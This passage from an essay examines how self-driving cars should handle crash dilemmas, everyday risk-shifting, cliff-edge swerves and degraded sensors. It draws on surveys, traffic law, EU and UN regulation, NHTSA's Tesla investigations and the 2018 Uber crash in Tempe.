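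Lawlor replies that they have misunderstood the method. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson coined the name "trolley problem" for the puzzle of why a bystander may divert a trolley, killing one person to save five, when a surgeon may not kill one person for organs that would save five. The puzzle depends on the differences between the cases. Lawlor compares such cases to laboratory experiments, which isolate one variable and aren't meant to resemble the outside world. If uncertainty or responsibility matters, a philosopher can add it to a case, for example with a 1% risk, as Lawlor did, or a motorcyclist who jumps a red light.

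He is right that thought experiments can handle the features Nyholm and Smids care about, as he demonstrates with his own cases. But neither side thinks a company can decide what a car should do about five people in the road by looking up what the bystander should do about five people on a trolley track, and that is the point that matters most for car makers.

Lawlor's defence also leaves one point unanswered. A company chooses for a whole fleet and for people who disagree about morality, so somebody has to settle who has the authority to choose. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez therefore argue that emergencies call for a political approach instead of the usual search for the right answer to a moral dilemma.

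### Traffic law and the duty of care

J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and his colleagues at Ford think that politics has already answered most of this question through traffic law. Ford has a policy of always following the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes says the project began when they asked whether this policy applies to automated driving, and when a self-driving car may ethically break a traffic rule.

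In the resulting paper, D'Amato and colleagues, with Gerdes as last author, treat driving as a social contract that courts and legislatures have worked out over a century. The core of the contract is a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. The car owes this duty to each person separately and may not breach it towards one person to rescue another. The car should put this duty first, avoiding collisions second, and obeying the traffic code third.

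The car may therefore break a traffic rule when a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would prevent it, and obeying the rule would do more harm. American courts can similarly excuse a human driver who broke a rule to prevent a greater and immediate harm, under the defence of necessity. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court said that a driver may prudently leave his lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

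The group turns this into software by drawing three zones around the car. Other road users in the outermost zone may force the car to brake uncomfortably. The middle zone, the duty-of-care envelope, is the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care. It depends on the car's speed, the road surface and what other people can reasonably be expected to do. The innermost zone, the collision envelope, is the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error.

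Suppose a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes around her and returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, crossing would bring that vehicle inside the duty-of-care envelope, so the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. Lawlor reaches the same verdict, and staying in the lane probably also saves lives in a head-on case like this one. The group adds that the rule limits the crash by keeping new people out of it, and that nobody at the company has to calculate what a life is worth.

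This body of law developed around people who have a fraction of a second to react. Courts usually decide afterwards whether a particular driver deserves punishment or should pay damages. Even if a court would forgive a driver for braking in a panic, braking may not be the best policy for a million cars. D'Amato and colleagues point out that nothing in the traffic code or the appeal decisions obliges a driver to consider the overall harm of a crash, but this doesn't settle whether a manufacturer should.

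They can answer that legislators are free to change the rules, and that self-driving cars will follow the new ones more reliably than people do. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't show that the present rules are right.

Another problem is that, to simplify the weighing of harms, the group considers only whether a collision occurs, not how severe it is. Suppose the car could save the pedestrian by squeezing past an oncoming van and clipping its mirror. That would breach the duty owed to the van's driver, so under this rule the car must hit the pedestrian. The group warns that an overly large envelope can rule out useful escapes, but even a very small one would rule out this one.

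### Small risks in ordinary driving

Even in ordinary driving, every car continually shifts small risks from one person to another. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that most of the ethical choices arise here rather than in emergencies. For example, a car travelling between two others has to choose its position in the lane, and moving away from the vehicle on its left makes a collision on that side less likely but one on the right more likely. Hard braking is not a reasonable way to avoid this choice, because there is no emergency.

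A 2014 Google patent, whose inventors include Dmitri Dolgov, describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves towards the small car. That may well be the safest position overall. But suppose it raises the chance of hitting the small car from 10 in a billion to 12 in a billion each time. Over a billion such encounters, two more small cars would be hit, and their drivers never agreed to the added risk.

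*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 18 specialists about another ordinary choice. A self-driving car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rules. Because the group was small and 12 of them were academics, the study can identify relevant considerations but can't show how much weight the public would give them.

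Ordinary driving determines how often emergencies arise and how bad they are, although a theory of lane position won't help decide what the car should do once a child has run out. In Santa Monica, driving 2 mph slower would probably have made more difference than any rule about swerving. Ordinary driving also bears on Lawlor's unanswered question, because nobody can say which risks are negligible in an emergency without some view of the risks that cars may impose every day.

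### Turning a principle into a cost function

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, show how a motion planner can put a principle about risk into practice. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculate it separately for each side. A crash between a car and a cyclist is far worse for the cyclist, and one of them may also have a much better view of the other. The planner can use any of three costs:

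own cost = (*w*/*N*) Σ *γ* × risk to the car from each road user

others' cost = (*w*/*N*) Σ *γ* × risk to each road user from the car

collective cost = (own cost + others' cost)/2

The sums cover all *N* other road users and every time step in the plan. The factor *γ* sets the weight of later time steps, and *w* sets the weight of risk relative to progress. The planner then searches for the path that keeps the chosen cost low without straying too far from the car's route and target speed.

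An invented example shows why the choice of cost function matters. A car can pass a cyclist closely, with a 0.1% chance of a collision that has a severity of 50 for the cyclist and 1 for the car. Or it can move farther from the cyclist, which cuts that chance to 0.01% but adds a 0.05% chance of hitting an oncoming car, with a severity of 20 for each car. The table leaves out *w*, *N* and *γ*, which are the same for both options.

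| | Own cost | Others' cost | Collective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 0.0010 | 0.0500 | 0.0255 |
| Move out | 0.0101 | 0.0150 | 0.0126 |

A planner that minimises its own cost passes closely, and one that minimises the collective cost moves out.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested their planner in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging traffic and highway driving. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising collective risk lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the car minimising its own risk turned across the road before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the car minimising collective risk waited for the vehicle to pass. Minimising only other people's risk worked worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

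These are changes in a calculated cost, and nobody knows how much they would reduce injuries. The other vehicles in the simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about what the car would do.

Averaging the two costs is an ethical choice. In the example with the cyclist, the collective planner shifts some of the risk onto an oncoming driver who was keeping to her own lane. Lawlor would presumably want to limit that shift. The planner could minimise the collective cost on condition that no uninvolved person faces more than some small added risk, ε. The car could hardly overtake anything if ε were zero, while a large ε would make the condition ineffective and leave the car just minimising harm. Much of the disagreement between the two camps could be expressed as a disagreement about how large ε should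 be.

### What people prefer

In experiments that Björn Meder and colleagues published in 2019, participants considered a self-driving car that could either brake in its lane or swerve, with some chance of hitting a road user either way. Their preferences shifted when the experimenters changed the stated probabilities, but less so when the probabilities were unknown. Participants tended to see staying in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected harm.

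Krügel and Uhl found that people were more willing to consider the number of lives at stake when no crash was imminent. They showed a representative sample of Germans a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to slide it left or right to where it should drive. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. Participants had to assume that a collision would kill everyone in the vehicles involved. Each person saw one of 29 situations, which varied in how many people were in the neighbouring cars, whether there was a cyclist on the right, and whether the participant was riding in the self-driving car.

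On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. The shift was modest. The researchers estimated that people moved an empty self-driving car about nine of the 99 steps when the passenger numbers changed from equal to five against one. Participants who imagined themselves on board moved it about as far, even though this raised their own risk. People also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant.

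The survey began with a representative sample of 4,104 people, but the study excluded the 56% who didn't answer both comprehension questions correctly. The remaining 1,807 may not have been representative, as they may have been more comfortable with numbers than most Germans. This may matter because, when the car was empty, people who solved a well-known arithmetic puzzle gave more weight to the number of passengers. It is also easier to put others' safety ahead of one's own in a survey than on a real road.

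The two sets of results are compatible. People seem willing to let a car shift small risks towards the smaller group in ordinary traffic, but reluctant to have it swerve at someone in an emergency. A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would need one policy for lane position and another for such emergencies.

A recent attempt to teach such preferences to a machine adds little. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a program on just two raters' choices between imagined crashes. The program picked the option with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of the test cases, while always swerving left would have done so in half of the full set of 200 scenarios. They attribute the result to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice, but two people's choices can't tell us much about what anybody else would prefer.

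Public preference is a limited guide to how the car should behave. D'Amato and colleagues note that in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, Americans tended to prefer that the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records die. European lawmakers have ruled out that kind of choice.

### What the rules require

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving banned any distinction based on age, sex or physical or mental condition in its 2017 report. It also said that a car may not offset victims against one another, and that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. This would protect the pedestrian on the pavement in Freak Wind. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and its members could not agree on why that differs from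 offsetting. Some argued that such programming is in everyone's interest while nobody knows who the victims will be. The commission leaned towards allowing a car to minimise casualties when everyone concerned is already in danger. It also held that no one can fully standardise decisions in genuine dilemmas in advance.

The German law of 2021 requires a self-driving car to have a system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life above other interests, and gives no weight to personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one life or another. The law leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the car may hit one person to save several others. It contains neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor its protection for uninvolved people, and it doesn't require the car to save the greater number. In Follow the Leader, a car that braked towards the five and a car that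 swerved into the first runner could apparently both comply. A decree of 2022 added that a car may not rank people outside it below its own occupants.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has similar rules for the whole Union. The car must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. It may not weigh personal characteristics or put its occupants' lives above those of people outside. The regulation contains no explicit instruction to hit the smaller group, though one could read "minimise risks" that way. It also requires makers to take the vulnerability of road users into account, which is in tension with the ban on weighing personal characteristics. A car may presumably give a cyclist more room than it gives another car, but it is less clear whether it may give a child more room than an adult because the child is more vulnerable.

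Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule for dilemma cases. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is useful for speed and attention but gives little help in choosing between victims, since nobody has established what a careful and competent driver would do in Follow the Leader. Such a driver would probably brake, if only because there would be no time to do anything else.

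In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a maker must present a safety case, a documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system. The binding version is not quite final; the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the draft regulation would count as adopted unless they objected within six months.

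A ban on unreasonable risk does not by itself settle whether a car should hit five people in the road or swerve into one on the pavement. Earlier UN guidelines also compared self-driving cars with a competent and careful driver, in situations such as another vehicle cutting in or the one ahead braking suddenly. Suryana and colleagues point out that these situations are ethically easy, because everyone involved is better off if the car responds well.

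## Should a car ever leave the road at a cliff to spare someone?

In the cases above, swerving puts someone outside the car at risk, but on a mountain road it may endanger only the passengers. Scientific American's *Driverless Cars Will Face Moral Dilemmas* describes a self-driving car carrying a family of four on a two-lane highway with a steep cliff at its edge. A child runs out after a ball, and the car can either hit the child or swerve towards the cliff. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* describes a version from an online game in which two lost hikers step out from a break in a rock face, and the car can miss them only by going over a 50-foot drop.

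The crash is unavoidable only if the hikers appear suddenly, because a careful car would take a blind bend slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it could see.

Unlike swerving onto a pavement, driving off a cliff doesn't endanger uninvolved people unless there is a road or a house below. But it is irreversible. If a car mistakes a shadow for a hiker, braking hard loses a few seconds and may cause another car to hit it from behind, while driving off the cliff probably kills its passengers without saving anyone.

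Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars, told Scientific American that such questions are popular with people who don't work on the technology. He doubted that a car would ever decide who lives and dies, and worried more about hackers. He may be right that the cliff case will hardly ever occur. But engineers who program a car never to leave the road have already chosen to keep the passengers on it, even if they never discussed what that would mean for hikers.

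### What people want from other people's cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, describes six online surveys that asked 1,928 people in the United States about sacrificing passengers. The researchers ran the surveys on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each participant 25 cents. In the main scenario, a car could either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

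| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to kill one passenger or ten pedestrians? | 76% would sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each kind of car, imagining a relative on board? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
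| 4 | 267 | How would you share 100 points among different ways of programming the car? | Killing the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car that the government required to minimise deaths? | Median likelihood of 21 out of 100, against 59 for an unregulated car |

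People approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for a larger group, and wanted others to have them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because fewer people would die if every car minimised deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that puts her first. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but most participants disliked the idea and said they would be less likely to buy a car regulated this way. If such a law delayed the switch from human drivers to safer self-driving cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

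The argument about delay rests on what people said in 2015 about a product they couldn't buy, and the researchers warned that these attitudes might not last. Many people now encounter self-driving cars as taxis, and someone who wants a ride home is unlikely to compare crash settings. But one news story about a robotaxi driving its passenger off a cliff could deter many riders.

The simplest cliff case has one person in the road and one in the car. In the second study, 23% of people approved of the car sacrificing its passenger in that case, a finding that deserves more attention than it usually gets.

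### Replications and criticism

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 commentary on the surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues objected that the scenarios put participants inside the car, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik then tested whether this mattered in *Autonomous Vehicles*. In each of two experiments, 300 people divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Participants who imagined themselves only as the passenger put less into the car that swerves than into the other car, by about £10,000 in one experiment and £6,000 in the other. Those told they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put more into the car that swerves, by about £30,000 and £28,000.

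These are large differences, but a buyer's choice of car hardly affects her safety as a pedestrian, because any car that hits her will almost certainly belong to somebody else. The new wording seems to have changed the question from which car to own to which rule all cars should follow. The results suggest that people might accept a common rule if they thought about both roles, but are weaker evidence that anyone would buy the self-sacrificing car while the other kind was on sale.

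Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, also found that answers depend on the role people imagine. They ran four experiments in Germany with about 1,400 people, who answered as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could either hit the people in the road or hit an obstacle, such as a boulder, and kill everyone on board. People in the passenger's role were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger. Even so, in a repeat of the first experiment with 365 people from a research panel, most of them would have sacrificed one passenger to save two or more pedestrians. A fifth experiment, which used a technique that hides each participant's answer, gave no sign that people were just trying to look unselfish.

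Preferences also differ between countries. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. Most British participants wanted to buy a car that would save the most lives or protect their family, while the Japanese participants preferred one that would save pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory setting than one that let them choose. Takaguchi and colleagues also mention a survey of 580 people in China, who would pay more for a car that protects its occupants.

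### Driving towards the drop

People may behave differently at the wheel than in a questionnaire. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people in Germany into a virtual-reality car. In some trials, participants drove on a mountain road with a rock face on one side and a steep drop on the other. A group of two to seven people appeared out of the fog in one lane, and the other lane ended in a chasm. Participants had four seconds to pick a lane.

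Participants drove towards the chasm in 52% of trials with two people in the road, 57% with three, 63% with four and about 70% with five or more. About 39% of participants always chose the chasm and 20% never did. When the other lane held one person instead of a chasm, 95% of choices spared the larger group. So participants gave their own lives some extra weight, though less than the researchers had expected.

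*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication. It adds that some participants thought the car was too slow to kill anyone. The car was travelling at 36 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. On a dry road, a real car needs 6 to 7 m to brake to a stop from that speed. The simulator took away control 15 m before the collision, so a car with working brakes could still have stopped at that point.

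A virtual cliff is also much less frightening than a real one, and the participants were mostly young, with an average age of 24. Results from other simulator studies vary widely. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), lists rates of self-sacrifice ranging from none in a study of 15 people to 82% in a study of 40.

Even if the simulators were perfectly realistic, we couldn't turn these results directly into a rule for self-driving cars, because the participants were alone in the car and risked only themselves. We might admire a taxi driver who drove off a cliff alone to spare five strangers, but few of us would think it acceptable with a customer in the back. A company that programs a car to leave the road is likewise risking its passengers' lives.

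### Do passengers have to bear the risk?

The case for sacrificing passengers depends partly on how many lives are at stake and partly on who created the danger. The passengers chose to travel by car and benefit from the trip, while the hiker gets nothing from it. Germany's ethics commission took a similar view in its rule on uninvolved people, which Mayer and colleagues interpret as protecting pedestrians from being sacrificed for passengers. But Bergmann and colleagues report that the commission also thought it incompatible with human dignity to expect people to sacrifice themselves in an unavoidable dilemma.

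At a cliff, these two positions seem to conflict, because either the hiker or the passenger is likely to die. One way to reconcile them is to treat the protection for pedestrians as a ban on steering into them. Under that rule, a car must not swerve into a hiker to avoid going over the edge, but it does not have to drive over the edge to avoid a hiker who has stepped into its lane.

The argument that whoever created the risk should bear the harm is also less convincing for a robotaxi than for a car with a human driver. A robotaxi passenger didn't choose the car's speed or write its software. The risk comes mainly from the company, which can pay compensation but can't take the passenger's place in the crash.

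The public seems to care who caused the danger. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden about a car that could either hit a fallen rock, killing everyone on board, or swerve into pedestrians. Respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices when the pedestrians were on a crossing, but in only 61% when they were jaywalking. They sacrificed the passengers in 89% of choices when the pedestrians were children.

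These percentages don't apply directly to the cliff case. In the Swedish survey the car had to swerve to kill the pedestrians, whereas at the cliff it has to swerve to spare them. Some of the 78% may come from a dislike of swerving into people. The drop from 78% to 61% is more informative because the road layout was the same in both versions.

Consent might justify a sacrifice that would otherwise be wrong. Passengers could agree in advance to ride in a car that might drive off a cliff to save a larger group. But they would have to understand what they were agreeing to, and a sentence deep in an app's terms of service wouldn't be enough. Children couldn't consent. If many riders refused, the company would need to offer them a car that wouldn't sacrifice its passengers, which brings back the social dilemma.

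A carmaker's duties to its customers don't entitle them to priority over everyone else. *All things equal*, a study of experts' opinions on such dilemmas, cites reports that Mercedes-Benz had announced it would put the safety of its cars' occupants above that of other road users. A carmaker can obey the EU and German bans on putting occupants first and still refuse to kill its passengers deliberately, because refusing to drive a customer off a cliff is different from swerving into a cyclist to spare the customer a broken arm.

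Lawlor's rule covers passengers too, since he counts people in a car that is driving lawfully as being in a safe space. So if hikers step out in front of the car, it should brake and stay on the road. His rule is less clear when the hikers are also where they should be, as on a road with no pavement, because everyone is then in a safe space. The car would presumably still brake in its lane, since the rule doesn't require it to save everyone.

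The word "lawfully" seems to mean that passengers would lose their protection if the software took the bend too fast, even though they had no part in that mistake. It would make more sense for their protection to depend on what they did themselves.

### When would the swerve save lives?

All these arguments assume that there really are people in the road. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios contained no uncertainty about outcomes. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) replaced certain death with a stated chance of serious injury or death. Participants programmed a car that would either hit five pedestrians in a tunnel or swerve into the wall, and they were less willing to make it swerve as the risk to the driver rose. But it was still certain that the pedestrians were there.

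A car can't. It has only a detection, which may be a false positive. Suppose a car detects five people ahead, each with an 80% chance of dying if it brakes in its lane. Its one passenger has a 90% chance of dying if it goes over the edge. These numbers are illustrative. If *p* is the probability that the people are really there, then

expected deaths if the car stays = *p* × 5 × 0.8 = 4*p*

expected deaths if the car swerves = 0.9.

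Swerving lowers expected deaths only if 4*p* is greater than 0.9, so *p* must be above 0.225. The passenger's risk isn't multiplied by *p*, because going over the cliff is equally dangerous whether or not the people are there.

With the same risks for each person, the break-even probability depends on how many people are in the road and how many are in the car:

| People ahead | With one passenger | With four passengers |
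|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never worth swerving | Never worth swerving |
| 2 | 0.56 | Never worth swerving |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

On these numbers, the car carrying a family of four in Scientific American's example should stay on the road even if there is no doubt that the child is there. Swerving would cause 3.6 expected deaths and prevent 0.8.

Even a good detector can fall short of the 0.225 threshold if the real event is rare enough. Suppose a fleet comes upon five people inside its stopping distance, beside a drop, once in every 10 million miles, and its cars wrongly detect such a group once in every 100,000 miles, which is several years of driving for most people. False alarms then outnumber real cases by a hundred to one, so *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01, well below the threshold.

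Over 101 alarms, only one of which is a real emergency, a fleet that always brakes in its lane kills about four people, all in the real emergency, while a fleet that always swerves kills about 91 passengers, 90 of them in false alarms.

Someone who wants to minimise harm can reply, correctly in principle, that the car should swerve only when *p* is above 0.225. To get from 0.01 to 0.225, the car would need further evidence that was about 29 times as likely to appear if the people were real as if they weren't. A second sensor might provide it, as long as the same thing didn't fool both sensors. But the car gets closer to the people while it checks.

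The maker would also have to know that when the software reports a 30% probability, the people are there about 30% of the time. Engineers can check this for ordinary pedestrians, whom their cars meet constantly, but they might have only a handful of real cases of five people beside a cliff. Simulations could supply more cases, but only with the kinds of false alarm that somebody has thought to simulate. Sabotage is also a risk, similar to Rajkumar's worry about hackers. If a car will drive off a cliff to spare five pedestrians, someone could probably use five convincing dummies to make it do so.

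Braking has none of these problems, because it helps in a real emergency and does little harm if the alarm is false. It also weakens the case for swerving. If hard braking cut each person's risk of death from 80% to 20%, staying in the lane would cause only one expected death if the people were real. The car would then need to be more than 90% sure that they were real before it swerved.

An empty car is different because going over the edge after a false alarm destroys only the car, provided no one is below. At $150,000 a car, responding to 101 alarms, only one of them real, would cost about $15 million and save four people, or roughly $3.8 million per life. A city might reasonably accept that price for its empty robotaxis, but it would want to know what is below the cliff.

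When a car has passengers, swerving can be right in a single imagined case but wrong as a fleet-wide policy. In a survey question about five people in the road, their presence is certain (*p* = 1). Someone who would sacrifice one passenger to save them can still consistently oppose a policy of swerving, because the company has to choose what its cars will do after every such detection, including the false ones. Until its detectors can tell real groups from false ones reliably enough in these rare conditions, its cars should brake as hard as they can and stay on the road. The calculation behind this policy gives a passenger's death the same weight as a hiker's.

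## What should a car do when its sensors are degraded?

Fog, glare and dirt hide people from a car's sensors and also make false alarms more common. False alarms were the main argument against letting a car drive off a cliff to spare people in the road. A car in these conditions needs a way to estimate how reliable its sensors are, and a plan for when it can't rely on them.

### How cameras, lidar and radar degrade

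Most self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor because each kind has different weaknesses. The self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had eleven cameras, a lidar with a range of over 100 m and eight radars with a range of up to 180 m, according to the NTSB.

Low sun can overload part of a camera's image, so that a lorry and the sky behind it become a single white patch. Fog reduces contrast until a grey car looks much like the air around it, and a spot of mud on the lens blocks part of the view.

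Lidar supplies its own light and works well at night, but each pulse has to cross the fog twice. Meteorologists define visibility in fog as roughly the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light. If visibility is 100 m, a pulse that reflects off a pedestrian 50 m away crosses 100 m of fog in total, so it returns with about 5% of the strength it would have in clear air. Droplets near the car also reflect some of the light, and software can mistake a cloud of spray or exhaust for something solid.

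Radar works much better in fog because its waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. But its resolution is low, so it may fail to separate a pedestrian from the parked van beside her. It also gets strong echoes from harmless metal such as drain covers and overhead signs, and wet snow on the bumper can block it.

Hardware can also fail. A loose connector that cuts off a sensor's data is easy to detect, but a knock that turns a lidar by one degree is harder to notice. That rotation shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by almost 0.9 m, which is enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane.

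### Noticing the problem

A car can check its sensors against each other, since an object that shows up on lidar and radar should usually be visible to the cameras too. It can also check them against a map. If the lidar normally picks up a mapped building from 80 m but today does so only from 30 m, something is wrong with the lidar or the air. Engineers can also train software to recognise haze, glare or a dirty lens in camera images.

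These checks can fail because an empty road and a road hidden by glare may both produce no detections. The checks are harder for a car with only one kind of sensor, because it has to judge the quality of its images from the images themselves.

Federal investigators have been examining this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies on the driver to take over when it can't handle a situation. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar in favor of cameras alone, and it introduced software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions,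 in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Nine is a small number for such a large fleet, but limitations in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying these crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some may be missing.

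In March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions to answer by 12 August (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency does not seem to have announced a recall or closed the case since.

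The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It wants to know whether public statements by the company and its chief executive are accurate, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to watch more closely in fog, and a less noticeable alert makes him more likely to miss the moment when he needs to take over.

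The letter also asks for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar improved safety, but it doesn't show that radar would have prevented these crashes.

### Where to set the threshold

Detection software usually produces a score, and the maker sets the threshold above which the car acts. Lowering it reduces missed hazards (false negatives) but increases false alarms (false positives).

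Suppose a detector gives an average score of 0 to harmless things such as shadows, steam and plastic bags. It gives real hazards an average score of 4 in clear weather and 2 in fog. In each case the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Car brakes above a score of | False positives per 10,000 harmless things | False negatives per 100 hazards, clear weather | False negatives per 100 hazards, fog |
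|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,587 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 2 | 228 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | 84 |

In clear weather, a car with a threshold of 2 misses 2 hazards in 100. To miss as few in fog, the maker would have to lower the threshold to 0, and the car would then brake for half of the harmless things it met. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better sensing or software can reduce both.

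The best threshold depends on what the car is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *B* the harm that the manoeuvre prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the manoeuvre causes if it isn't. Acting lowers expected harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If hard braking prevents 100 units of harm in a real emergency and causes 1 unit in a false alarm, the car should brake hard whenever *p*, the probability that the emergency is real, is above about 1%. A needless swerve is more dangerous. If swerving also prevents 100 units but causes 25 in a false alarm, the car should swerve only when *p* is above 20%. Easing off the accelerator might prevent only 10 units but cause just 0.01, so it is worth doing when *p* is as low as 0.1%. A doubtful detection can therefore justify slowing down without justifying an emergency manoeuvre.

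Drivers call needless braking "phantom braking." NHTSA began investigating it in 2022 and closed the investigation, which had grown to cover 695,000 Teslas, on 2 July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In its letter about poor visibility, dated the same day, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false positives and needless braking in those conditions, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

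Drivers notice every false positive, and many will complain. They usually don't notice a false negative unless it leads to a crash or a near miss. A company that listens to its customers will therefore be under pressure to raise the threshold, even if a lower one would be safer.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber had to make this choice for its test cars, and it was mainly worried about false positives. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The road was dry, most of the street lights were working, and the system reported no sensor failure. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software misinterpreted the sensor data.

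The NTSB found that the software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched several times between the two before settling on a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. The software used an object's earlier positions to help predict its direction, so without them it often treated her as stationary. At other times it predicted she would travel along the lane to the left of the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

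The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 43 mph. It was programmed to wait one second before any emergency braking, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second the system could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because a false alarm could cause an extreme manoeuvre. According to the preliminary findings, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), the aim was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

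The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. After the delay the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent a collision altogether. It sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Volvo's automatic braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because the braking system's radars could have interfered with the self-driving sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

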